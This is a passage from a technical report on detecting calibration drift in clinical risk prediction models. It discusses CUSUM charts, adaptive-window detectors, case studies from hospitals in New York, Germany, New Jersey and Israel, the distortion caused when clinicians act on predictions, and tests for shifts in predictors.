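This is the calibration regression in another form, with a = log δ and b = γ. Setting δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, for example, halves every patient's odds. Each patient then contributes a weight W, which is log(g / p) if the outcome occurs and log((1 − g) / (1 − p)) if it does not. W is positive when the outcome fits the alternative better than the original prediction. The chart starts at zero and follows the rule

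Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

When several outcomes arrive at the same time point, Wₜ is the sum of their weights. The chart gives an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h.

Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 10% and the hospital wants to know if the true risk falls to 8%. Each patient without the outcome adds 0.022 to the chart's running sum, and each patient with it subtracts 0.223. While the predictions are right, the sum falls by an average of 0.0025 per patient. Resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative prevents a long period of accurate predictions from delaying a later alarm. Once the true risk is 8%, the sum rises by an average of 0.0024 per patient. This chart detects only overestimated risk, so the hospital would need a second one to detect underestimated risk.

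Franck and colleagues recalculate the chart's limit at every time point because the mix of patients changes. They simulate thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the current predictions are correct, and calculate the chart's value for each. They then set the limit so that only a chosen fraction of the simulated charts exceed it, discard those charts, and carry the rest forward to the next time point. With a fraction of 0.005, a well-calibrated model should give a false alarm once every 200 time points on average.

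In simulations with that setting, the average was between 205 and 234 time points. When Franck and colleagues doubled the true odds and supplied one prediction at a time, the chart raised an alarm after 37 predictions on average, and half of the alarms came within 29. They also tested the chart on a neural network that sorted photographs into vehicles and animals. The network's training images included no birds or aeroplanes. After 8,000 images without either, they introduced both, and the chart raised an alarm after 47 of the new images.

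Hospitals should expect slower alarms. In the simulations, each chart was designed to detect exactly the change that had occurred, and doubled odds are a large change. With predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulations, doubling the odds raises the chart by about 0.039 per prediction, 16 times as much as a fall from 10% to 8% does.

### The detector of Davis and colleagues

A CUSUM chart requires someone to specify in advance the change to detect, and its alarm does not identify which recent patients' data could be used to correct the model. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built at Vanderbilt University that addresses both problems.

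It begins with a calibration curve, which gives the observed risk for each level of predicted risk. Most evaluations draw one such curve from a fixed set of patients. Davis and colleagues revise theirs as each new outcome arrives, by a method called online stochastic gradient descent. In the simplest form, with the regression above as the curve, a patient whose outcome is y (1 if it occurred, otherwise 0) changes the two numbers as follows:

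a ← a + η(y − q)

b ← b + η(y − q) × log(p / (1 − p))

The step size η sets how far one patient can move the curve. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 10%, the curve is still perfect (a = 0, b = 1) and the step size is 0.01. If the outcome does not occur, a falls to −0.001. If it does, a rises to 0.009. When the model is calibrated, about nine such patients go without the outcome for every one who has it, so the changes cancel and the curve stays roughly where it is. If the outcome becomes rarer, a drifts downwards. Larger steps let the curve follow a real change sooner but also make it react more to chance variation.

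The distance between the model's prediction and the current curve estimates the calibration error for each patient. These errors go into an adaptive sliding window. After each new patient, the detector tests different splits of the window into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the newer part is higher by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm. The detector then drops the older part and gives the hospital the newer part as a set of patients that may be suitable for updating the model. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing, which makes the comparison more sensitive to small errors.

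The difference that counts as more than chance depends on the number of patients. In ADWIN, a widely used form of the adaptive window, the basic threshold is

ε = √[ln(4n / α) / 2m], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ patients, n is their total, and α is the tolerated false-alarm probability. With 5,000 patients in each part and α = 0.05, the averages would have to differ by 0.052 to trigger an alarm. Applied directly to outcomes, such a threshold would miss a fall in risk from 10% to 8%. Versions that account for the values' variance have lower thresholds, and distances from a smooth curve vary far less than outcomes, which are either 0 or 1. However, ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms assumes independent values, and successive points on a slowly moving curve resemble each other.

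Davis and colleagues report that the system detected calibration drift accurately in both simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it returned consisted mainly of patients from after the drift began. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) called it "highly accurate" in tests on simulated data. The delay before it detects drift depends on the size of the drift, the step size, the window's threshold and above all the number of outcomes per month, so a hospital would have to simulate its own case before relying on the system.

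Davis's doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), had already combined the detector with a test that recommends the simplest adequate update. Davis designed all of these methods for any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. But Franck and colleagues write that the 2020 method works only with logistic regression, so they present their own chart as the only one that monitors calibration without access to the model's inner workings. They seem to have confused the curve that Davis and colleagues fit to a model's predictions with the model itself. Both methods need only predictions and outcomes.

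In a 2026 paper on drift detection in general, Lu, Lu and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold that changes over time can give better model performance than any fixed one. Judging thresholds by model performance suits hospitals, which care more about having good predictions than about detecting every change. But the proof shows only that this improvement is possible, and a hospital would still need a sound way to adjust the threshold with few outcomes to learn from.

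### COVID-19 in New York

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test monitoring on large, rapid changes. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used records of 34,912 patients with COVID-19 at 12 Northwell Health hospitals in New York. Their models predicted whether a patient would survive for 28 days. A program checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, which moved forward 500 patients at a time. It updated the model whenever the integrated calibration index, the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk, exceeded 0.03.

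| Northwell's own survival model, without updates | Earlier patients, one hospital | Later patients, all 12 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,889 | 25,677 |
| AUROC | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| Calibration index | 0.047 | 0.119 |

Survival had risen from 77.0% among patients in the development and earlier test groups to 89.1% among the later ones. This rise of 12 percentage points is about as large as the final calibration index, so most of the error was probably a general overestimate of deaths. Updating only the model's constant reduced the index to 0.021.

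Levy and colleagues report that their system detected the drift immediately. But the index was already 0.047 among the earlier patients, above the threshold of 0.03, so the rule would have triggered an update before any later drift had occurred.

A fixed window also dilutes a new error with data from earlier patients. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model suddenly starts to overestimate every patient's risk by 4 percentage points. The average error in a window of 2,000 patients reaches 3 points only once 1,500 of them date from after the change. An error of 2 points would never reach that threshold, except by chance. That may be acceptable for a survival model in a pandemic, but for an outcome that affects only 2% of patients, an error of 2 points could mean the model predicts twice as many cases as occur.

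### Delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals

Slower changes are harder to interpret. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. For each condition at each hospital, the researchers trained a separate model on data from earlier years, then applied it to data from later years up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly from year to year. The table gives the results for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital.

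| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium, AUROC | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.962 |
| Delirium, share of stays with the diagnosis | 2.2% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Delirium, share of stays with an alert | 10.8% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Sepsis, AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Sepsis, share of stays with the diagnosis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Sepsis, share of stays with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

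The calibration curves for both conditions moved away from the ideal line at higher predicted risks. The heart centre's sepsis model showed a slight shift, and the kidney models showed none. This evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests, because the average calibration error showed no clear upward trend at either hospital. The shift was visible mainly in the shape of the curves, and with outcomes this rare, the upper end of a curve depends on few patients.

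Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the alert rate had risen by 45%. Even if every patient with sepsis had triggered an alert, at most 14% of alerts could have been correct in 2018 and at most 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers attribute it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Records also grew at the heart centre, but alert rates there stayed level.

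The study concludes from net benefit that the models remained as useful as before. Net benefit is the share of patients whom the model correctly identifies, minus a penalty for false alerts. The penalty depends on the alert threshold. For sepsis at the community hospital, the threshold was a risk of 2.67%, at which 36 false alerts count as much as one missed case. The 5.3 additional alerts per 100 stays therefore count about as much as missing one sepsis patient in eleven, a difference that a significance test could easily fail to detect. Nurses who answer the alerts might weigh them differently.

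The researchers suspect that calibration moved only for delirium and sepsis because of how the outcomes were labeled. The delirium and sepsis labels came from diagnosis codes at discharge, which can change with coding policy, while the kidney labels followed fixed laboratory criteria. If they are right, changes in coding caused part of the apparent drift. Treatment prompted by the alerts can also distort the recorded outcomes.

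### How long detection takes

Even a perfect record of outcomes reveals a small change slowly. Suppose all patients have a predicted risk p₀ of 10% and the true risk p₁ has fallen to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the hospital needs

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

= (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.271)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,660 patients.

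At 500 patients a month, this takes 3.3 months. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the hospital must wait another month for the last patients' outcomes, so it detects the change after 4.3 months. By then, more than 2,000 patients have received an inflated prediction.

| Predicted risk → true risk | Patients needed | Cases predicted | Delay at 500 patients a month | Delay at 50 patients a month |
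|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 5% | 240 | 24 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 10% → 8% | 1,660 | 166 | 4.3 months | 34 months |
| 1% → 0.8% | 18,200 | 182 | 37 months | 30 years |

Detecting a relative fall of one fifth takes roughly 170 to 180 predicted cases at any baseline risk, so rare outcomes require many more patients. The calculation assumes that the change is sudden and the data are available immediately. A gradual decline takes longer to detect. A hospital needs somewhat fewer patients if their predicted risks vary, because their outcomes are less uncertain than if everyone had the average risk.

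A CUSUM chart shortens the wait slightly. By a standard approximation, a chart that looks for a fall from 10% to 8% with a fixed limit of 4 gives an alarm on average about 1,270 patients after the change. At 500 patients a month, that is two and a half months, plus the month's wait for the outcome, which no statistical method removes. False alarms come about every 39 months. Testing each month's 500 patients separately for overestimated risk, at a rate of one false alarm per 40 months, would detect the change after 3.3 months on average, plus the same month's wait. The chart is faster because it carries evidence over from one month to the next.

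The delay also limits automatic correction. *Online Probability Recalibration for Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, a Gothenburg thesis on deaths in intensive care, studies how to adjust a fixed model's predictions when outcomes arrive late and only a limited store of recent, completed cases is available.

### False alarms and small hospitals

The usual 5% significance level applies to a single test. A hospital that tests a well-calibrated model on each month's patients has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With ten models, it should expect six false alarms a year. To reduce the yearly chance for one model to 5%, the hospital would have to run each monthly test at a level of about 0.4%. At that level, detecting the fall from 10% to 8% with 80% power takes about 2,900 patients instead of 1,660.

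More frequent checks need stricter limits. The setting of 0.005 that Franck and colleagues used in their simulations gives a false alarm on average every 200 months with monthly updates to the chart, but every 200 days with daily ones. Hospitals comparing monitoring systems should ask for the expected number of false alarms per year rather than the significance level.

False alarms take up staff time and can prompt updates that make a good model worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, every updating method left the intercept and slope further from their ideal values than no updating did, because the updates fitted the model to chance variation. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration performed best, though it advises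 hospitals to consider their sample size and event rate first. The two results are compatible if the data in the second paper contained real drift.

This trade-off is worst for small hospitals. A hospital that expects 10 deaths a year will usually record between 4 and 17 by chance alone, so an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.5 or 1.5 is weak evidence of drift. Pooling data with other hospitals provides outcomes faster but can hide a local change. If ten hospitals of equal size each have a true risk of 10%, and the risk falls to 8% at one of them, the pooled risk falls only to 9.8%.

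## Monitoring when clinicians act on the predictions

A model can look inaccurate because clinicians act on its predictions and help patients. If a high score prompts a clinician to treat and the treatment prevents the event, the record shows a high predicted risk with no event. Every method in the previous section would count this as an error.

The size of the distortion depends on the risk without treatment (r), the share of patients who receive treatment (s), and the fraction of the risk that remains after treatment (k). If treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike,

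observed rate = r × (1 − s × (1 − k))

Suppose a model gives every flagged patient a risk of 30%, and treatment halves the risk (k = 0.5).

| | Risk without treatment | Share treated | Observed rate | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clinicians use the model | 30% | 0% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Useful model, no drift | 30% | 100% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Drift hidden by treatment | 40% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |

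Consider a model that correctly predicts a 30% event rate without treatment among the patients it flags. If clinicians treat all of them and 15% have the event, the model seems to overpredict twofold. If the hospital responded by halving the predictions to 15%, they would fall below an alert threshold of 20%. The alerts and the treatment would then stop, and the event rate would return to 30%.

Hidden drift is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. Suppose the untreated risk rises from 30% to 40% while clinicians go from treating none of the flagged patients to treating half of them. If treatment lowers the risk to 20%, the average stays at 30%. A chart of overall outcomes would show no change, although untreated patients now have a risk one third higher than the model predicts.

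Treatment also distorts measured discrimination. In the earlier example with two groups of patients, the high-score group had a risk of 50% and the AUROC was 0.80. If clinicians treated that whole group and halved its risk, the AUROC would fall to 0.70, even though the model would still rank patients by untreated risk just as well.

### Fewer deaths at 11 New Jersey hospitals

A recent study of the Epic Deterioration Index gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Many US hospitals use this index, a score from 0 to 100, to find inpatients who are getting worse. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, the study appeared in NEJM AI in July 2026 and covered 23,132 high-risk adults at 11 of its hospitals, comparing patients from before and after the group introduced automatic alerts. Pennic (2026) reports that high risk meant a score above 60, and that the alerts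 went to mobile devices carried by rapid response teams, the staff who go to deteriorating patients on the wards.

Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. That reduction would lower the original death rate from 23.1% to 19.8%, so about a quarter of the raw fall probably reflects differences between the earlier and later patients.

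The study measured patients' outcomes and did not test any way of monitoring the model, but its figures show how the alerts could affect monitoring. If a model of in-hospital death had been perfectly calibrated for these patients before the alerts, its observed-to-expected ratio afterwards would be 18.6 / 23.1 = 0.81, and it would seem to predict about a quarter too many deaths. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, about 660 patients, fewer than 3% of those in the study, would be enough to detect a change this large. A hospital group of this size could therefore get a drift alarm soon after successfully introducing the alerts.

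The Hospitalist explains that the index predicts a composite outcome of rapid response activation, transfer to intensive care, cardiopulmonary arrest or death. At RWJBarnabas, the alert summons the rapid response team, so a high score can cause one of the events it predicts. The model would therefore seem to overestimate risk if judged by deaths, but to have become more accurate, or even to underestimate risk, if judged by activations.

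It is unclear how much of the fall in deaths was due to the alerts. RWJBarnabas Health reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record system and automatic notifications. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result only as an association, which is more appropriate for a before-and-after comparison because other care may have improved over the same period. If trained staff also recorded vital signs more often, more patients with milder illness could have crossed the threshold, which would lower the death rate in the high-risk group without preventing any deaths.

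### Monitoring untreated patients

Checking the model only on patients who received no extra treatment can mislead, because these patients are not typical, even though their outcomes still show what happens without it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model flags 100 patients with a risk of 20% and 100 with a risk of 60%, so that 40% of the alerts are correct. If clinicians treat 10% of the lower-risk group and 90% of the higher-risk group, 90 lower-risk and 10 higher-risk patients remain untreated, and 24 of these 100 have the event. The positive predictive value appears to have dropped from 40% to 24%, although nothing is wrong with the model.

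Within each group, however, the untreated patients still have the event at the predicted rate, 20% or 60%. The method in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) relies on this fact and monitors calibration rather than the overall error rate or the AUROC, which both depend on the mix of patients.

Their chart is a CUSUM based on scores. A score, in this statistical sense, measures how strongly one patient's outcome suggests that the calibration curve should move. Let yᵢ be 1 if untreated patient i has the event and 0 otherwise. Let qᵢ be the risk that the calibration curve from earlier untreated patients gives for this patient, and zᵢ the log-odds of the model's prediction. With the logistic calibration curve from the previous section, the chart's value after patient t is

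Cₜ = max over j of ( |Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ)| + |Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ) zᵢ| )

where both sums run from patient j to patient t. As long as the curve is right, the differences between outcomes and expected risks cancel out on average. After a change they add up. Taking the maximum over all starting points j means that nobody has to know when the change began, and the hospital doesn't have to specify its size or direction in advance, as it must for the standard CUSUM chart.

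The alarm limit has to change over time because clinicians may come to treat more or different patients, which changes who is left to monitor. Feng and colleagues set the limit with the same kind of simulation as Franck and colleagues, but choose a total false-alarm probability for the whole monitoring period, such as 10%, and spread it over the patients expected in that period. The simulations also allow for error in the initial calibration curve. The false-alarm rate still exceeded the 10% target when that curve was estimated from few patients, but approached the target as the number of patients grew.

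### Two assumptions about treatment decisions

The method is valid if either of two assumptions holds. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that, among patients with the same prediction, clinicians' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. A hospital can relax this assumption by also accounting for other recorded information that influences treatment. The assumption fails if clinicians act on signs that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks.

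The assumption of time-constant selection bias allows clinicians to act on signs that the model leaves out, as long as the effect of those signs stays the same. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk without treatment. Clinicians treat those who look worst, so the untreated patients have a risk of only 24%. If everyone's risk then rises by 10 points and clinicians select patients as before, the rate among untreated patients rises from 24% to 34%. The 6-point gap is the same before and after, so the chart shows the correct rise. But if clinicians also become better at spotting the sickest patients and the gap grows to 16 points, the untreated rate stays at 24% and the chart does not show the drift.

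Under this assumption, the chart must track changes in risk rather than in log-odds, because a constant gap in risk is not a constant gap in log-odds. Feng and colleagues recommend the risk scale even without this assumption, because clinicians find it more meaningful and it produced fewer false alarms. With a regularly retrained logistic regression and no real change in the data, the false-alarm rate was close to the 10% target on the risk scale and 16% on the log-odds scale.

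Feng and colleagues also simulated a change in clinicians' selection that masked the drift. When both changes began at the same moment, the chart's power dropped by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated. However, a single event such as a pandemic can change patients' risks and clinicians' treatment decisions at once, without anyone noticing that the model has become less accurate.

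### Over-trust and detection delay

The more closely clinicians follow a model, the fewer untreated high-risk patients remain to check it on. In simulations, Feng and colleagues compared three levels of clinician trust in the model. Without trust, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. With calibrated trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. With over-trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it.

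Clinicians' trust in the predictions delayed detection substantially when the change in risk was greatest among high-risk patients. Trust made little difference, and may even have led to earlier alarms, when risks changed most among both the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients, because the change was visible in the many low-risk patients who went untreated.

By a rough calculation, detecting a rise in untreated risk from 30% to 40% takes about 170 untreated patients. If a hospital flags 100 patients at this risk each month, reaching that number takes 1.7 months when clinicians treat none of them, 3.4 months when they treat half, and almost three years when they treat 95%.

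Clinicians often leave alerts unanswered. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a one-year non-randomised trial in which a model flagged 2,906 ward patients and staff chose whether to respond. They reassessed or treated 1,409 of them (48.4%) within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of that group and in 2.07% of the other 1,497 patients, or about 31 of them. With so few arrests, detecting a one-fifth fall in the risk of this second group would take nearly six years. These patients may also have looked healthier than those whom staff chose to reassess.

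Feng and colleagues conclude that passive monitoring may not be enough when drift is concentrated in patients whom clinicians nearly always treat. They mention warning clinicians against over-reliance, as the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues does, or withholding recommendations for randomly selected patients where this is ethical.

### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues tried the chart on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a random forest on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea or vomiting after surgery from information available beforehand, such as age, sex, smoking and blood tests. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. After using 200 patients to set up the chart, they began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a false-alarm probability of 20%.

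The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. Feng and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not show which of these was responsible.

They also tested a version of the model retrained after every 10 patients, using 40% of the patients for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUROC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63, and the chart detected no change in calibration. This is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because splitting the data delayed the start of monitoring until October 2020. That was months after the original chart had begun to rise, and the baseline already included pandemic patients.

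The example shows that the chart can run on real hospital data, but not that it works when clinicians act on a model's predictions, because the data were retrospective and no anaesthetist had seen the predictions. The analysis also assumed conditional exchangeability, meaning that patients with equal predictions would have been equally likely to feel sick without extra drugs, whether or not they received them. That would be wrong if the model did not include a history of nausea and anaesthetists gave more drugs to patients who had one.

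### Modelling the treatment decision

A hospital can estimate how likely each patient was to receive treatment and use this to weight the outcomes of untreated patients, instead of simply discarding treated ones. In the example with 200 flagged patients, an untreated patient from the higher-risk group had a 10% chance of remaining untreated and so counts as 10 patients, while one from the lower-risk group had a 90% chance and counts as 1.1. The weighted positive predictive value is again 40%. But the 10 untreated higher-risk patients now represent 100, so one more or one fewer event among them changes the result by 5 percentage points.

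*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares such designs for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The model predicts a patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and the clinician decides whether to arrange one. The paper covers three things a hospital could monitor, each with either ordinary data or data from patients whose follow-up was randomised. The table gives the requirements for ordinary data.

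| What the hospital monitors | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive and negative predictive value | A preliminary study of whom clinicians treat, and some treated and untreated patients of every kind | Can miss a problem in one group |
| The same values in chosen subgroups | The same, plus a minimum value for each subgroup | Needs more data before monitoring starts |
| Over-confident predictions in any chosen subgroup | A tolerated error, but no preliminary study | An alarm is harder to interpret |

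All three also require that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions. Randomisation removes that requirement.

In the simulations, the risk of readmission with or without follow-up suddenly rose by 10% or 20%, for all patients or for a subgroup. A naive chart that ignored clinicians' decisions detected the change fastest when all patients' risk rose, but partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, the one that checked for over-confidence was consistently the most powerful.

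Feng and colleagues therefore favour that check with ordinary data for this model, but it has a drawback for hospital use. They call a prediction below 50% over-confident if it is lower than the true risk, and one above 50% over-confident if it is higher. A prediction of 10% for a patient whose true risk is 20% counts as over-confident, but a prediction of 30% for a true risk of 15% does not. Most alerts for rare events involve predictions below 50%, so the check would catch underestimated risks but not the overestimates that produce false alarms. The simulations only raised risks, which is the change the check can detect when predictions are low.

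Randomisation sped up detection when the risk changed among patients with follow-up, who would otherwise have appeared less often in the data, but slowed it when the risk changed among patients without follow-up. It made little difference to the over-confidence check. These results come from simulations in which the researchers knew that clinicians had no hidden reasons for their decisions, which a hospital cannot be sure of.

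### Withholding alerts at random

If a hospital suppresses a random fraction of alerts, the affected patients form a comparison group that clinicians did not select. Staff can still treat these patients on their own initiative, so the group's outcomes reflect the risk under usual care without the alert. A model built on records from before any alerts existed was meant to predict this risk.

The objection to withholding alerts is that some patients may die because nobody received a warning. RWJBarnabas would need to withhold about 680 alerts to detect a rise of one fifth, from 23.1% to 27.7%, in the risk of death among high-risk patients without alerts. If the alerts caused the whole fall in deaths, withholding that many would lead to 22 more deaths by the adjusted figures, or 31 by the raw ones. Withholding only a few alerts a month would spread these deaths over a longer period, but detecting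 the rise would still require withholding about 680 alerts in total.

Two randomised trials make it hard to assume that withholding alerts is harmless. One, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, tested a warning system based on nurses' notes in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in those without. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trial with 15,965 patients, also found fewer deaths within 90 days when doctors received the alerts. Neither result applies automatically to another model or hospital.

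Withholding alerts from some patients is easiest to justify before a hospital knows whether the alerts help. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned stepped-wedge trial, a design that introduces a system to groups of patients in random order until all have it. This provides a fair comparison without permanently excluding anyone. But no comparison group remains once the rollout is complete, so the trial cannot reveal drift in later years.

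Comparing patients on either side of the alert threshold avoids having to withhold alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) did this with 9,938 patients at Stanford, where the Epic index triggered an alert at a score of 65. Patients just above and just below that score should be nearly alike except for the alert. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a composite of rapid response activations, transfers to intensive care and cardiopulmonary arrests. At RWJBarnabas, by contrast, activations alone rose, which suggests that the same index can appear to overpredict at one hospital and underpredict at another, depending on how staff respond.

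Repeating the Stanford comparison would show whether the alert's effect had changed, which would help separate drift from the effects of treatment. But the comparison is slow, since the original took almost two years of data, and it is informative only for patients with scores near the threshold. For patients with much higher scores, whom clinicians nearly always treat, a hospital still has to choose between relying on assumptions it cannot verify and withholding some alerts. Relying on the assumptions is easier to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives, provided the hospital also tracks whom its clinicians treat.

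## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

A hospital has a patient's predictors and score as soon as the model runs, long before it knows the outcome. It can use them to compare recent patients with those from a reference period, such as the months that supplied the development data. If a predictor's average has moved by a fifth of its standard deviation, about 200 recent patients give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, provided the reference group is much larger. A hospital that scores 500 patients a month reaches that number in 12 days. The comparison can show that patients or their records have changed, but not that the predictions have become less accurate.

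With a fixed reference period, slow changes add up until a test detects them. A moving reference, such as the previous month, can miss them because each month closely resembles the one before. The reference should also cover the same season as the current data, or influenza patients may trigger an alarm every winter.

### Single predictors

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one predictor in two groups of patients. For every value x, it takes the share of each group at or below x, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

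D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

With 1,000 patients in each group, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough, so a large hospital will get alarms for changes that hardly matter. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) used this test to compare a model's training data with later patients. Lactate and albumin, a blood protein, differed significantly in 2021 but not in 2023, and the paper attributes the difference to COVID-19. The 2023 result does not prove that the two predictors had returned to normal, because the test can miss a real difference when there are too few patients.

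The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, measures the size of a change, not its statistical significance. It divides a predictor's range into bins and sums (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share) over the bins. By convention, a value above 0.1 counts as a notable shift. In the earlier order-set example, the share of patients with a lactate order rose from 10% to 80%, which gives an index of 2.5. Ten new patients would be enough to reveal that change, since about eight would have an order, compared with about one before.

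Testing many predictors separately increases the number of false alarms, as does repeating the checks every month. A hospital that tests 91 predictors at the 5% level should expect four or five false alarms each time.

### The test kit at Clalit

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organization, detected a real change by monitoring its model's predictors. The model uses 48 predictors to estimate a patient's risk of a hospital stay within a year, and Clalit uses the estimates to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. The developers trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019, then tested it on data from the following year.

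In mid-2023, the monitoring system flagged a change in patients' last recorded value of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. An investigation found that Clalit had switched to a new LDH test kit in March. Because the model uses each patient's last value, the switch affected that value only when the patient next had the test. The distribution of values therefore kept moving away from the original for 18 months.

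To estimate the effect on predictions, the investigators ran the model retrospectively at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, the correction changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues suggest that such errors could be clinically meaningful. That is plausible for larger errors in patients close to a priority cut-off, but hard to believe for most patients, since a nurse would hardly treat a risk of 20.1% differently from one of 20.0%.

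The case still supports input monitoring, because the outcome takes a year to observe. Clalit could not have fully checked its April 2023 predictions against outcomes until April 2024. However, Noori and colleagues do not report how many other alarms the system raised, so the staff time such monitoring requires is unknown.

### Many predictors at once

Tests on single predictors miss changes in how the predictors combine. For example, 20% of patients may have a high lactate and 20% may have low blood pressure, both in the reference period and now, even though the share with both has changed.

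| | Reference period | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 16% | 4% |
| High lactate only | 4% | 16% |
| Low blood pressure only | 4% | 16% |
| Neither | 76% | 64% |

Separate tests on lactate and blood pressure would show no change, even though the group with both signs, probably the sickest patients, has shrunk by three quarters.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all predictors together. It requires a kernel, a function that measures how similar two patients are. A common choice is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical patients and approaches 0 as they become less alike. The squared discrepancy is

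MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are random patients from the reference period, y and y′ are random recent patients, and E is the average over such pairs. If the two groups have the same distribution, patients are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is zero. With this kernel, any difference between the distributions makes it positive. In the example, with each sign coded as 0 or 1 and σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.7863 within the reference group, 0.7640 within the recent group and 0.7707 between them, so MMD² is 0.0089.

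To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, analysts pool the patients, divide them at random into two new groups of the same sizes, recalculate the value, and repeat this many times. The change is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value at least as large. The test does not identify which predictor changed. Its power depends on σ and on how the analyst scales the predictors. With dozens of predictors, chance variation in most of them can hide a real change in one.

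Analysts can also train a classifier to distinguish earlier patients from new ones. They label each patient by period, train the classifier on half of the patients and test it on the rest. In the example, a classifier that predicted "new" for patients with exactly one of the two signs would be right 62% of the time if the groups were the same size. With 1,000 patients in the test half, any accuracy above 52.6% would be statistically significant. Analysts can start looking for a cause among the predictors that the classifier relies on most.

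The classifier can use any difference between earlier and later patients, even an irrelevant one. After the Boston intensive care units changed record systems in 2008, it would have identified almost every later patient from the new item codes alone. Admission dates and record numbers cause the same problem. Analysts should leave out anything that changes over time but has no effect on the model.

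### The model's own scores

A hospital can apply the same tests to the model's scores, which clinicians act on. Tests on the scores do not flag changes in predictors that hardly affect the predictions, and they can detect small changes in several predictors that together raise or lower the scores.

If the only change is a prevalence shift, the scores even reveal how common the outcome has become. In the earlier two-group example, 80% of patients with the outcome and 20% of patients without it were in the high-score group. If π is the unknown prevalence, the share of patients with high scores is

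h = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)

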